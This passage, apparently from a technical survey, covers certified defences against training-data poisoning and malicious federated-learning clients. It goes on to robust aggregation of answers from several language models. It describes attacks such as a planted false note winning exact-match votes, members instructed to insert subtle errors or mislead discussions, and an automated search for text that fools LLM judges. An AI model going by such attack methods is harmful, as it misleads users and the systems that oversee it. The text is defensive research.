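|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
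| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Voting makes up for much of the members' weakness, especially on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are easy to learn from a few examples. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is much lower than the 94% reached by the seven-member baseline of Andreina and colleagues, whose members each had the full training set, although the networks were different. The protection is also limited, because nine edits are only 0.02% of the 50,000 training images.

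Adding members raises the largest possible certificate, which is k/2 for k members, but makes each member less accurate. The best number of members depends on the size of the attack. Against 10 edits on CIFAR-10, a group of 50 members has a certified accuracy of 46.4% and a group of 250 has 44.3%. Against 20 edits, the figures are 19.4% and 34.0%.

Most of this loss disappears if the attacker can change only labels. Every member can then learn general features from all the images without labels, and learn the classes from the labels in its own share. With 1,000 members on CIFAR-10, this version had a clean accuracy of 89.0%, and at least half the test images had certificates against 392 changed labels. It depends on trustworthy images, since a planted image could influence the features all members share.

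### Overlapping training sets

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces Finite Aggregation, which gives larger certificates even though each example goes to several members. The method divides the data into kd parts and sends each part to d of kd members. Each member receives d parts, on average 1/k of the data, as before. One edit now reaches d members, but they make up the same share of the vote as one member out of k.

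The improvement comes from looking at how those d members vote. If a member votes for the winner, corrupting it can shorten the lead over a given rival by two votes. If it votes for some third class, the loss is only one vote, and if it already votes for the rival, there is nothing to lose. Let $M_j$ be the members that receive part j, and $v_i$ the class that member i votes for. An edit in part j can then shorten the lead of c over c′ by at most

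$$D_j = \sum_{i \in M_j}\left(1 + \mathbf{1}\{v_i = c\} - \mathbf{1}\{v_i = c'\}\right)$$

The prediction is safe against ρ edits if, for every rival, the ρ largest values of $D_j$ add up to no more than the lead, or the lead minus one vote if the rival would win a tie.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a cat. With disjoint training sets, three of six members vote for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. One edit can turn a cat vote into a dog vote and produce a tie at two. With overlapping sets, six of 12 members vote for cat and two for each of the others. Each part of the data goes to two members, and no two members that share a part both vote for cat. One edit can remove at most one cat vote and add at most two dog votes, which leaves cat ahead by five to four. If both members had voted for cat, the edit could have produced a tie at four, so the improvement depends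 on disagreement between members that share data.

With d = 32, the method raised certified accuracy by up to 3.1 points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on GTSRB, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The gain can shrink for large attacks. With k = 50 on CIFAR-10, it was 3.9 points against 10 edits and 0.6 against 20. Certified accuracy fell slightly in some settings, such as by 0.8 points against 15 edits on GTSRB with k = 50 and d = 8. These losses are consistent with the proof, which shows that the new certificate is at least as large as the old one for the same set of votes, but not that members trained on overlapping data vote as well as the members they replace.

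This requires d times as much training, so for k = 50 and d = 32 the operator has to train and run 1,600 networks. Better ways of dividing the data may also add little robustness. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible robustness when members use the most data-efficient learning method available. The conjecture is unproved, and a constant factor can be large in practice, but the result suggests that an operator may gain more from members that learn well from little data than from a better way of dividing the data.

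### A run-off between the two leading classes

Under plurality, a member that votes for neither of the two leading classes doesn't affect which of them wins. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) gives these members a second vote. In the first round, each member votes for its top class, and the two classes with the most votes advance. In the second, every member votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

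This requires more than a single label from each member. A ranking is enough, or the aggregator can later ask each member to choose between the two finalists. The aggregator never adds or averages the scores, so an enormous score still counts as one vote.

Suppose seven members vote on A, B and C. Three put A first, two put B first and two put C first. The members that prefer B or C all have A as their second choice, and ties go to the class that comes first in the alphabet. The attacker corrupts members that originally voted for A:

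| Corrupted members | First round (A, B, C) | Finalists | Second round | Run-off winner | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 2 | A and B | A 5, B 2 | A | A |
| One, now voting for B | 2, 3, 2 | A and B | A 4, B 3 | A | B |
| Two, one now voting for B and one for C | 1, 3, 3 | B and C | A is out | B or C | B |

One corrupted member can overturn the plurality vote. In the run-off, the two members that prefer C support A over B, and A still wins.

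Corrupting any other single member would also fail. To keep A out of the second round, the attacker must give both B and C more votes than A. If the corrupted member had voted for A, A keeps two votes, so B and C would each need a third, and one member cannot vote for both. If A reaches the second round, it leads either rival five to two, so it still wins four to three after one switched vote. With two corrupted members, the attacker can eliminate A in the first round, as in the last row, or beat it in the second by switching two votes.

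### Why both rounds need a certificate

A change in the first round can still overturn a prediction that has a large lead in the second. Suppose there are 15 members, five for each class, and A is again the second choice of everyone who prefers B or C. A reaches the second round on the tie-break and beats B by ten to five. If only the second round mattered, that lead would be safe against two corrupted members. But if a single A voter switches to B, the first round gives B six votes, C five and A four, so A is eliminated before second choices are counted.

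The attacker can also replace the runner-up. If C would do better than B against A in the second round, the attacker may take votes away from B so that C gets through. Rezaei and colleagues therefore calculate how much poisoning each route requires and use the smallest amount.

They begin with the gap between two classes in a given round:

$$g(c, c') = n_c - n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}\{c < c'\}$$

For c′ to overtake c, the attacker needs at least g/2 edits, rounded up, if each edit affects one member. Overtaking c with two rivals at once is harder to count, because each switched vote can go to only one of them. A vote moved from c to the first rival closes that rival's gap by two and the other's by one. If the gaps are i and j, the number of edits needed is at least

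$$T(i,j) = 1 + \min\{T(i-1,\,j-2),\; T(i-2,\,j-1)\}$$

when both gaps are at least 2, and half the larger gap, rounded up, otherwise. The cost of eliminating the winner in the first round is the smallest such number over all pairs of rivals.

To win the second round, a rival must first overtake the original runner-up, unless it is the runner-up, and then beat the winner head to head. The same edits may help with both, so the attack needs at least as many edits as the harder of the two steps. The certificate is the smaller of the minimum calculated for the first round and the lowest minimum calculated for any rival in the second. In the example with seven members, A's first-round gap to both rivals is 2, and T(2, 2) is 2. A's second-round gap is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4, which also takes two edits to close. The certificate is therefore 2, meaning that the prediction survives any attack with fewer than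 two edits. A Deep Partition Aggregation certificate of 2 would also cover attacks with exactly two edits.

These calculations allow a corrupted member to rank the classes in any order. With disjoint training sets, the certificate also covers members that an attacker controls directly, and an operator could use the run-off to defend against them without changing how anyone trains.

### What the run-off gains

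Added to Finite Aggregation, the run-off raised certified accuracy by up to 4.8 points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on GTSRB, compared with plurality on the same members. These largest gains come from attacks so big that most certificates fail anyway. On MNIST, for example, certified accuracy against 500 edits rose from 32.0% to 36.8%. Typical gains are smaller, as in these results for CIFAR-10 with k = 50:

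| Training sets and rule | Networks | 5 edits | 10 edits | 15 edits | 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint, plurality | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Disjoint, run-off | 50 | 59.8% | 49.1% | 36.0% | 21.3% |
| Overlapping, plurality | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Overlapping, run-off | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |

The second row is the most useful for an operator with limited computing power. Against 15 edits, the run-off on 50 networks does as well as plurality on 1,600, and against 20 edits it does better. These percentages varied by about 0.2 points across repeated training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. In another setting, training the networks on one graphics processor took about 3 hours for the disjoint version and 47 hours for the overlapping version.

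The run-off can lower clean accuracy, because members that are unreliable on an input also vote in the second round. Rezaei and colleagues describe the loss as slight, which is consistent with the results for small attacks. On GTSRB with k = 100 and d = 32, certified accuracy against five edits fell from 48.4% to 48.2%.

They also report a much larger gain of more than 27 points over Finite Aggregation on CIFAR-10, but almost none of it comes from the run-off. In that setup, each member averages the scores of 32 networks trained on the same data. These members already had a certified accuracy of 47.0% against 20 edits under plurality, and the run-off raised it to 47.6%. With 16 networks per member, the plurality figure was only 26.0%, but doubling the number of networks in the other settings never added more than a point. The jump therefore probably comes from some other change in training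 rather than from averaging more networks. Rezaei and colleagues called their results the state of the art in 2023, so the claim covers only methods published by then.

### From training examples to clients

If every owner trains its own member on its own data, a certificate has to be based on the number of dishonest owners rather than the number of planted examples. A dishonest owner can plant any number of examples but still controls only one vote, so the bound for manipulated members applies directly.

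Many data owners have too little data to train a useful model alone. Federated learning lets them train one together, but a single malicious client can ruin it, since simple averaging of parameters doesn't limit the effect of one client's update. Using medians or trimmed means of the updates limits the damage to the parameters, but doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction stays the same.

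Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, combine joint training with a vote. They choose groups of k clients at random from all n, train one model per group and take a plurality vote among these models, which are now the members. A client may belong to several groups. If m clients are malicious, the share of possible groups that contain at least one of them is

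$$q = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

In the worst case, every model from a group with a malicious client switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. If q is the share of such groups, the prediction is safe if the winner leads by more than 2q of all votes. With 1,000 clients in groups of 10 and 20 malicious clients, about 18% of groups contain a malicious client, so the winner has to lead by about 37 percentage points. With 100 malicious clients, about 65% of groups contain one, so even a unanimous vote is not safe.

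Larger groups train better models but are more likely to include a malicious client. The small groups in the experiments also worked when data was divided fairly unevenly among clients. On MNIST with a very uneven division, certified accuracy was still 83% with 10 malicious clients.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the random groups as FLCert-P and adds FLCert-D, which puts each client in exactly one group by hashing its user ID. One malicious client can then change only one vote, and the certificate is the earlier formula for ρ, with clients in place of edits. With 500 groups, the winner must lead by about 200 votes to be safe against 100 malicious clients.

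Hashing can produce very uneven groups. If a hash spreads 1,000 clients over 500 groups at random, about 68 groups will probably be empty. An operator who knows all the clients in advance could assign them evenly instead, because the proof only requires that a malicious client cannot change any client's group.

### Certain and probable guarantees

With disjoint groups, the operator trains every model in the vote and can count the votes exactly. With random groups this is usually impossible, since there are more than 10²³ ways to choose 10 clients from 1,000, so the operator instead trains a sample of the models and uses it to calculate a lower limit on the winner's share of the full vote. If that limit is not above one half, the system abstains.

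The 2021 and 2022 experiments both allow a 0.1% chance that at least one certificate in the test set is wrong. The guarantee is deterministic if the operator trains a model for every possible group. This was feasible for HAR, a dataset of smartphone sensor readings from 30 users, because 30 clients form only 435 pairs.

| Experiment | Models | Guarantee | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups of 10, MNIST, 1,000 clients | 500 sampled | 99.9% probability | 88% with 20 malicious clients |
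| All pairs, HAR, 30 clients | all 435 | Certain | Above zero with up to 8 malicious clients |
| FLCert-D, MNIST, even data, 1,000 clients | 500 | Certain | 81% with 100 malicious clients |
| FLCert-D, MNIST, uneven data, 1,000 clients | 500 | Certain | 74% with 100 malicious clients |
| FLCert-P, CIFAR-10, 100 clients | 20 sampled | 99.9% probability | Zero with one malicious client |

The last row follows from the size of the sample. Splitting the 0.1% over 10,000 test images permits an error of $10^{-7}$ for each. If all 20 models agree, the lower limit on the winner's share is $(10^{-7})^{1/20}$, or 45%. That is below one half, so the system has to abstain even when the models are unanimous. At least 24 models would have to agree for the limit to exceed one half. With 500 models, the limit for a unanimous vote is 96.8%, and sampling lowers the largest possible certificate only slightly,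 from 66 malicious clients to 60 in the first experiment in the table.

The 0.1% applies to one fixed test set, and the chance of at least one wrong certificate grows as a deployed system answers more queries. The certificate also describes the vote of all possible groups, most of which nobody trains. After an attack, a new sample of models could give a different answer if the full vote is close.

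Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of guarantee for poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, Deep Partition Aggregation had certified accuracies of about 46% against 10 planted images and 34% against 20, and its guarantees had no chance of error. Methods based on random samples stayed below 40% and 25%, and their guarantees had a 0.1% chance of error. The assumptions about the attacker differ slightly, but these results favour disjoint training sets when the operator can choose. FLCert-P can do better than FLCert-D against very large attacks if there are enough models to sample.

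Both versions can run without increasing the clients' workload. On the uneven MNIST data with 100 malicious clients, FLCert-D reached a certified accuracy of 73% with the same training and communication per client as a single federated model. The server still has to store 500 models and run all of them for every query.

### What the certificates leave out

All these certificates compare the predictions of two differently trained systems on the same input, so they do not cover changes to the input. An altered input can make honest members wrong without any poisoning, and the certificate may then guarantee that poisoning would not change the wrong answer.

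This matters for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants training examples with a small pattern, the trigger, and later adds the trigger to an input. The certificate limits how much the planted examples can change the prediction for an input with the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that this protects the system only if the trigger would fail without poisoned training data. In the FLCert experiments, certified accuracy was similar with and without triggers, probably because small patterns do not affect clean models much. An attacker who optimises the change to the input against the members, as in a transfer attack, could reduce or reverse the lead. To protect against both attacks at once, a certificate must also cover changes to the input.

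Certified accuracy is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the attacker can choose a new set of edits for every test input. The system trains only once, so the same edits have to work on all inputs. Wang and colleagues calculated the difference for a single edit on CIFAR-10 with 50 disjoint training sets. The guaranteed accuracy was 67.9% when they counted each image separately and 68.8% when they considered the whole test set together. The difference could be larger for bigger attacks, but calculating it quickly requires too much computation.

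The certificate holds only if the attacker stays within the assumed limit on edits to the training data or on malicious clients. If anyone can register as a client, one person can simulate hundreds of phones, and each counts as a separate client. The certificate then depends on registration checks to keep the number of fake clients within that limit.

Anything that all members share can also allow one edit to change more than one vote. Levine and Feizi found an example in the code they started from, which adjusted the images using averages over the entire training set, even when a network trained on only a small part of it. A single planted image would have influenced every member slightly, so the proof would not have applied. They fixed this by calculating the averages separately for each member. A pretrained model that all members start from causes the same problem if an attacker could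 have poisoned its training data.

Finally, the proofs assume an honest aggregator. In FLCert, the server assigns clients to groups, combines their updates, stores the models and counts the votes. An attacker who controls the server can return any class, regardless of the certificate. Where one organisation holds all the training data, an outside auditor could check for such tampering by repeating the hash and retraining a few ensemble members, since training is deterministic. In a federated system the data stay with the clients, so an auditor would need their cooperation.

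## Voting on text answers from several language models

Counting votes is easy when members choose from a fixed list of classes, but language models write sentences, and two correct answers rarely match word for word. The aggregator has to group answers by meaning before counting them, and an attacker can exploit the grouping method.

### Which answers count as the same

Suppose a company asks five language models how long it keeps customer records. The correct answer is 30 days, and an attacker controls two of the models.

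| Member | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1, honest | We keep them for 30 days. |
| 2, honest | The company deletes customer records after 30 days. |
| 3, honest | Thirty days from the last order. |
| 4, manipulated | The retention period is 300 days. |
| 5, manipulated | The retention period is 300 days. |

If the aggregator counts exact strings, the false answer wins with two votes, because the correct answers are all worded differently and get one vote each. If it groups the answers by the number of days, the correct answer wins by three to two. Under exact matching, even ten honest members would lose to the two identical false answers if each worded the correct answer differently.

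The simplest solution is to require a fixed format, such as a number or the letter of an option, so that the earlier vote counts apply without change. For open questions, the aggregator can use another language model to check whether two answers make the same claim, but an attacker may then write text that misleads this model.

It can also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This method can miss small but important differences. "The retention period is 30 days" differs from the false answer by a single character, and its embedding may be closer to the false answer's than to the embedding of "Thirty days from the last order".

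### How much exact matching helps an attacker

In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) calls this the consistent minority effect and measures it on an assistant that answers questions about company policy from stored notes. The attacker added one false note to ten true ones. For each question, the system ran the model five times, each time with five of the 11 notes drawn at random, and combined the answers, so all the votes came from one model rather than from different models.

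In 15 scenarios, each run once, the attack succeeded 14 times (93.3%) when the aggregator counted exact strings. A language-model judge then labelled the same answers as correct, malicious or neither. Counting these labels instead of strings reduced the successes to two (13.3%).

Over 30 repetitions of each scenario, the success rate with verdicts was 37.8%. If that is the true rate, a set of 15 runs has about a 4% chance of two or fewer successes, so the first result was unusually good. Sharma did not repeat the exact-string count. With 14 successes in 15 runs, exact matching has a 95% interval of 70% to 99%, so it is very probably worse than using verdicts, but the 80-point difference in the first set overstates the gain.

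Most of the remaining 37.8% comes from the random draws. Each run includes the false note with probability 5/11, so there is a 41.5% chance that at least three of the five runs include it. Sharma uses this figure as an upper limit on the attack's success rate. With a pool of 20 notes, the limit falls to 10.4%, and the measured rate was 8.0%.

The proof of this limit assumes that a false answer needs more than half the runs to win, but the algorithm returns an answer with the most common of the three verdicts. With seven runs, three malicious answers would beat two correct ones and two labelled "neither". The operator can prevent this by returning an answer only when more than half the runs share its verdict.

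A lower attack success rate also doesn't mean that users get more correct answers. In Sharma's illustration, three versions of "I don't know" outvote two false answers, so the attack fails but the user still doesn't get the correct answer. The verdicts also require a judge that can recognise a malicious answer. The test scenarios specified the correct and false answers in advance, but a deployed aggregator usually has to group answers without knowing which claim is true.

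### Choosing the most typical answer

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) describes SecMAS, a rule that scores each answer instead of forming groups. An answer's score is the sum of its embedding's similarities to the m − f − 2 closest embeddings of other answers, where m is the number of answers and f is the largest number of manipulated members the operator expects. The answer with the highest score wins.

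With ten members and f = 2, each answer's score uses the six answers closest to it. If two manipulated members send identical text, each has the other's answer as one close neighbour, but its other five neighbours are honest answers that probably differ from it.

The test used 500 tasks from fields such as law and healthcare. Each answer came from a group of ten members running a mix of six language models, and the attacker controlled two members of one group. The attacker rewrote the false answers over 15 rounds, using feedback from a copy of the system. The attack succeeded on almost no tasks under SecMAS, but on up to 100% under other rules, such as having a language model summarise all the answers.

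In the targeted attacks, however, the false answers were very different from the correct ones, so these tests provide little evidence about a change from 30 days to 300. The proof doesn't cover such changes well either. With ten members and f = 2, if every honest answer has a similarity above 0.95 to the correct answer, the proof guarantees only that the chosen answer's similarity to it is above 0.49. A second theorem limits how close the chosen answer can be to the attacker's. As stated, it cannot hold when the false answer is almost identical to the correct one, because it then contradicts the first theorem.

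### Credibility learned from past answers

In many systems, the members read one another's answers before the final decision, so a manipulated member can also mislead honest ones. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, respond by learning how far to trust each member. Every member starts with a credibility of 0.5. After each query, the system rates the final answer with a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates each member's contribution c to it. The member's credibility is then multiplied by

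$$1 + \eta\, c\, r$$

where η sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.2, a member responsible for half of a completely wrong answer loses 10% of its credibility, and after ten such answers it has 35% of its original credibility left. A trusted coordinator model receives the credibility scores along with the answers and writes the final answer.

The main experiments used five copies of a small language model, three of which were instructed to introduce subtle errors. Adding credibility scores to the coordinator raised accuracy in nearly every setting. With Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 65% to 75.5%. Accuracy fell by seven points for one model on open research questions, although Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the gains as consistent.

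On GSM8K, plain majority voting did better than credibility scores, even though three of the five members were adversarial. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to errors in rating the members' contributions to mathematical reasoning. They also found that adversarial members sometimes switched to the correct answer. Another likely reason is that adversarial members who make different errors give different wrong numbers, so the two honest members can win the vote if both answer correctly.

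The method depends heavily on the judge that rates contributions. Replacing GPT-4o mini as the judge with a much smaller model reduced Qwen2.5's accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, accuracy stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five members were adversarial, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge strong enough to rate the members well might do better by answering the question itself.

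### Excluding suspected members before the vote

*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, a defence meant to identify manipulated members from the content of their messages. STAR uses a language model to check every sentence and assign a confidence to each judgement. A member's suspicion score is the sum of these confidences over the sentences judged false. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system corrects the member's message before others read it and ignores the member's final vote.

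Each experiment had five members, all running the same language model, and two of them were manipulated. The members discussed each question for three rounds. The questions came from three multiple-choice datasets. Luo and colleagues also tested the two parts of the defence separately. The table shows averages over their 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack.

| Defence | Questions answered correctly |
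|---|---|
| None | 33.0% |
| Exclusion from the vote only | 45.0% |
| Correction of messages only | 63.8% |
| Both | 69.8% |

Exclusion alone achieves about a third of the full gain. By the time of the vote, the manipulated members have already persuaded some honest ones, and removing two votes doesn't undo that. Correction helps much more, but the checking model also writes the correct statement into the discussion, so some of the gain may come from adding another model that can answer the question. Testing the checking model alone would show how much.

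STAR identified more than 70% of manipulated members in every setting. If it catches each one with a probability of 70% and its misses are independent, at least one of two manipulated members keeps its vote 51% of the time. This detection rate does not measure how often the defence wrongly excludes honest members. Honest members that give long answers are at particular risk because the suspicion score is a sum, so several weak doubts about a long honest answer can add up to a higher score than a single doubt about a short false one. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the false conclusion added only 0.4 to the score.

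### Writing the answer together

Voting and excluding members both help little when most members support the same false answer and nobody can identify them. In *The Consensus Trap*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) prove a limit for any rule that uses only the final answers and treats all members and answers alike. A three-to-two vote for A can occur when A is correct and two members are corrupted, or when B is correct and three are corrupted. Because the votes are identical, no such rule can return A more than half the time in the first case and B at least half the time in the second.

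Their alternative lets members influence the reasoning before there is an answer to vote on. The members take turns adding at most 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to one shared text. An honest member can correct a mistake, and the next member continues from the corrected text. The system produces five such texts and takes a plurality vote on their final answers.

Liu, Du and colleagues tested five language models on six sets of mathematics and logic problems. In each group of five, they gave one to four members a private hint that a certain wrong answer was definitely correct. When three or four members had the hint, writing together was on average 25.1 points more accurate than voting on separate answers. For Llama-3.3-70B with three misled members, accuracy on a task of tracking seven objects rose from 0.8% to 89.1%.

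With one or two misled members, the average gain was only 0.1 points, and some losses were large. On one set of algebra problems with two misled members, Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 64.1%. Discussing complete answers before a second vote was also a poor substitute, since it lowered accuracy by 5.2 points compared with a simple vote when most members were honest and raised it by only 4.0 points when most were misled.

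The misled members had little influence. In a smaller test with 32 questions, Liu, Du and colleagues measured how each turn changed the log-odds of the correct answer against the planted one. On average, an honest turn added 0.352 and a misled turn subtracted only 0.047, so two honest turns easily outweighed three misled ones. The misled members still read the shared reasoning and often followed it, which a member under an attacker's full control would not do.

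A manipulated member could be more dangerous here than in a vote, because every member contributes to all five texts and the current writer can end a text. It could write the false answer on its first turn and end the text there. Unless an honest member finishes first, it might decide all five texts by itself. *The Consensus Trap* leaves attackers that adapt to the procedure for future work.

The three methods therefore suit different situations:

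| Method | What the operator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility scores | A rating after each query and a capable, trusted judge | Wrong ratings give trust to the wrong members |
| Exclusion with correction | A model that can recognise false statements | It misses manipulated members or excludes honest ones |
| Writing together | Access to the members during generation, and corrupted members that respond to good arguments | A fully controlled member can end the text early |

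The accuracy figures aren't comparable across these methods, because the tasks, the models and the attackers' strength all differed. Exclusion with correction has the most direct support if an operator has a reliable checking model and expects an honest majority. Writing together is the most promising method when hidden instructions might affect most members, but it needs testing against members that actively sabotage the text.

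### Committees of judges

Language models also grade the answers of other models, and an answer can contain text designed to change the grade. In his thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan developed an automated search for such text. The search succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against a single judge, the small model Gemma-3-4B. A majority vote among seven different models reduced the success rate to 19.3%, and committees of five to seven models reduced it by 47 to 55 percentage points.

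Gemma-3-4B was the most vulnerable open model, so part of the improvement may come from adding stronger judges rather than from voting. Maloyan attributes the gain to the variety of models, and notes that the jury theorem cannot explain the result for Gemma-3-4B because its accuracy as a judge does not exceed 50%.

Using different models doesn't prevent attacks from transferring between them. Text that fooled one open model also fooled another up to 62.6% of the time. If text that fools Gemma-3-4B had a 62.6% chance of fooling each of the other six judges independently, about 63% of all attempts would fool a majority of the seven. The measured rate was 19.3%, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 30% under the same assumption of independence. An adaptive attacker could also search for text that fools four of the seven judges at once.

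### Aggregating evaluators' scores

Some decentralized networks pay independent operators to run language models. Other participants, the evaluators, score the outputs, and the combined score determines the payment. In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), who work for the company DGrid AI, simulated such a network with five evaluators and 2,000 outputs.

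The median of the five evaluator scores had a correlation of 0.748 with a measure of word overlap between the output and a reference answer, compared with 0.581 for the mean. Much of this difference comes from one evaluator, whose scores had a correlation of −0.487 with the overlap measure. Removing that evaluator might have helped as much as using the median instead of the mean, and the best single evaluator did about as well as the median, with a correlation of 0.754. All the evaluators also compared outputs with the reference answer, which a real network would not have for new questions.

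The median failed when most evaluators were malicious. When four of the five evaluators deliberately lowered their scores, the average payment to the models' operators fell by 57.2% under the median and 52.1% under the mean. The network drew three evaluators for each output, so at least two were always malicious and determined the median. The trimmed mean gave the same results as the median because the two are identical for three scores.

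Tian and colleagues also tried trust weights, which rise when an evaluator's score is within five points of the combined score on a ten-point scale. Average differences were between 0.9 and 2.1 points, so nearly every evaluator's weight rose to the upper limit, and the rule then behaved like the plain mean. A more basic problem is that the rule rewards agreement with the group even when the group is wrong.

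### How many independent votes a committee has

Language models can share mistakes like any other members, and many of these experiments used copies or repeated runs of a single model. A committee of seven can therefore have far fewer than seven independent votes. If ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors, a common estimate of the effective number of votes among n models is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

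The effective number of votes is the number of independent models whose share of wrong answers would vary as much from question to question as that of the actual models. If the correlation between models' errors, ρ, is 0.1, seven models have about 4.4 effective votes, but if ρ is 0.5, they have only 1.75. Adding more models cannot raise the number above 1/ρ.

To estimate ρ, the operator needs a set of questions with known answers. If two models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and are both wrong on a share j of the questions, the correlation is

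$$\rho = \frac{j - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}$$

For example, two models that are each wrong on 20% of questions would both be wrong on 4% if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on 10%, the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.375, and seven such models have about 2.2 effective votes.

With text answers, it also matters whether the models make the same mistake, because models that give different wrong answers split their votes. The operator should record how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer, grouping answers as the deployed system does. Repeating the measurement on questions with injected text is useful because models that rarely fail together on ordinary questions may still be vulnerable to the same attack.
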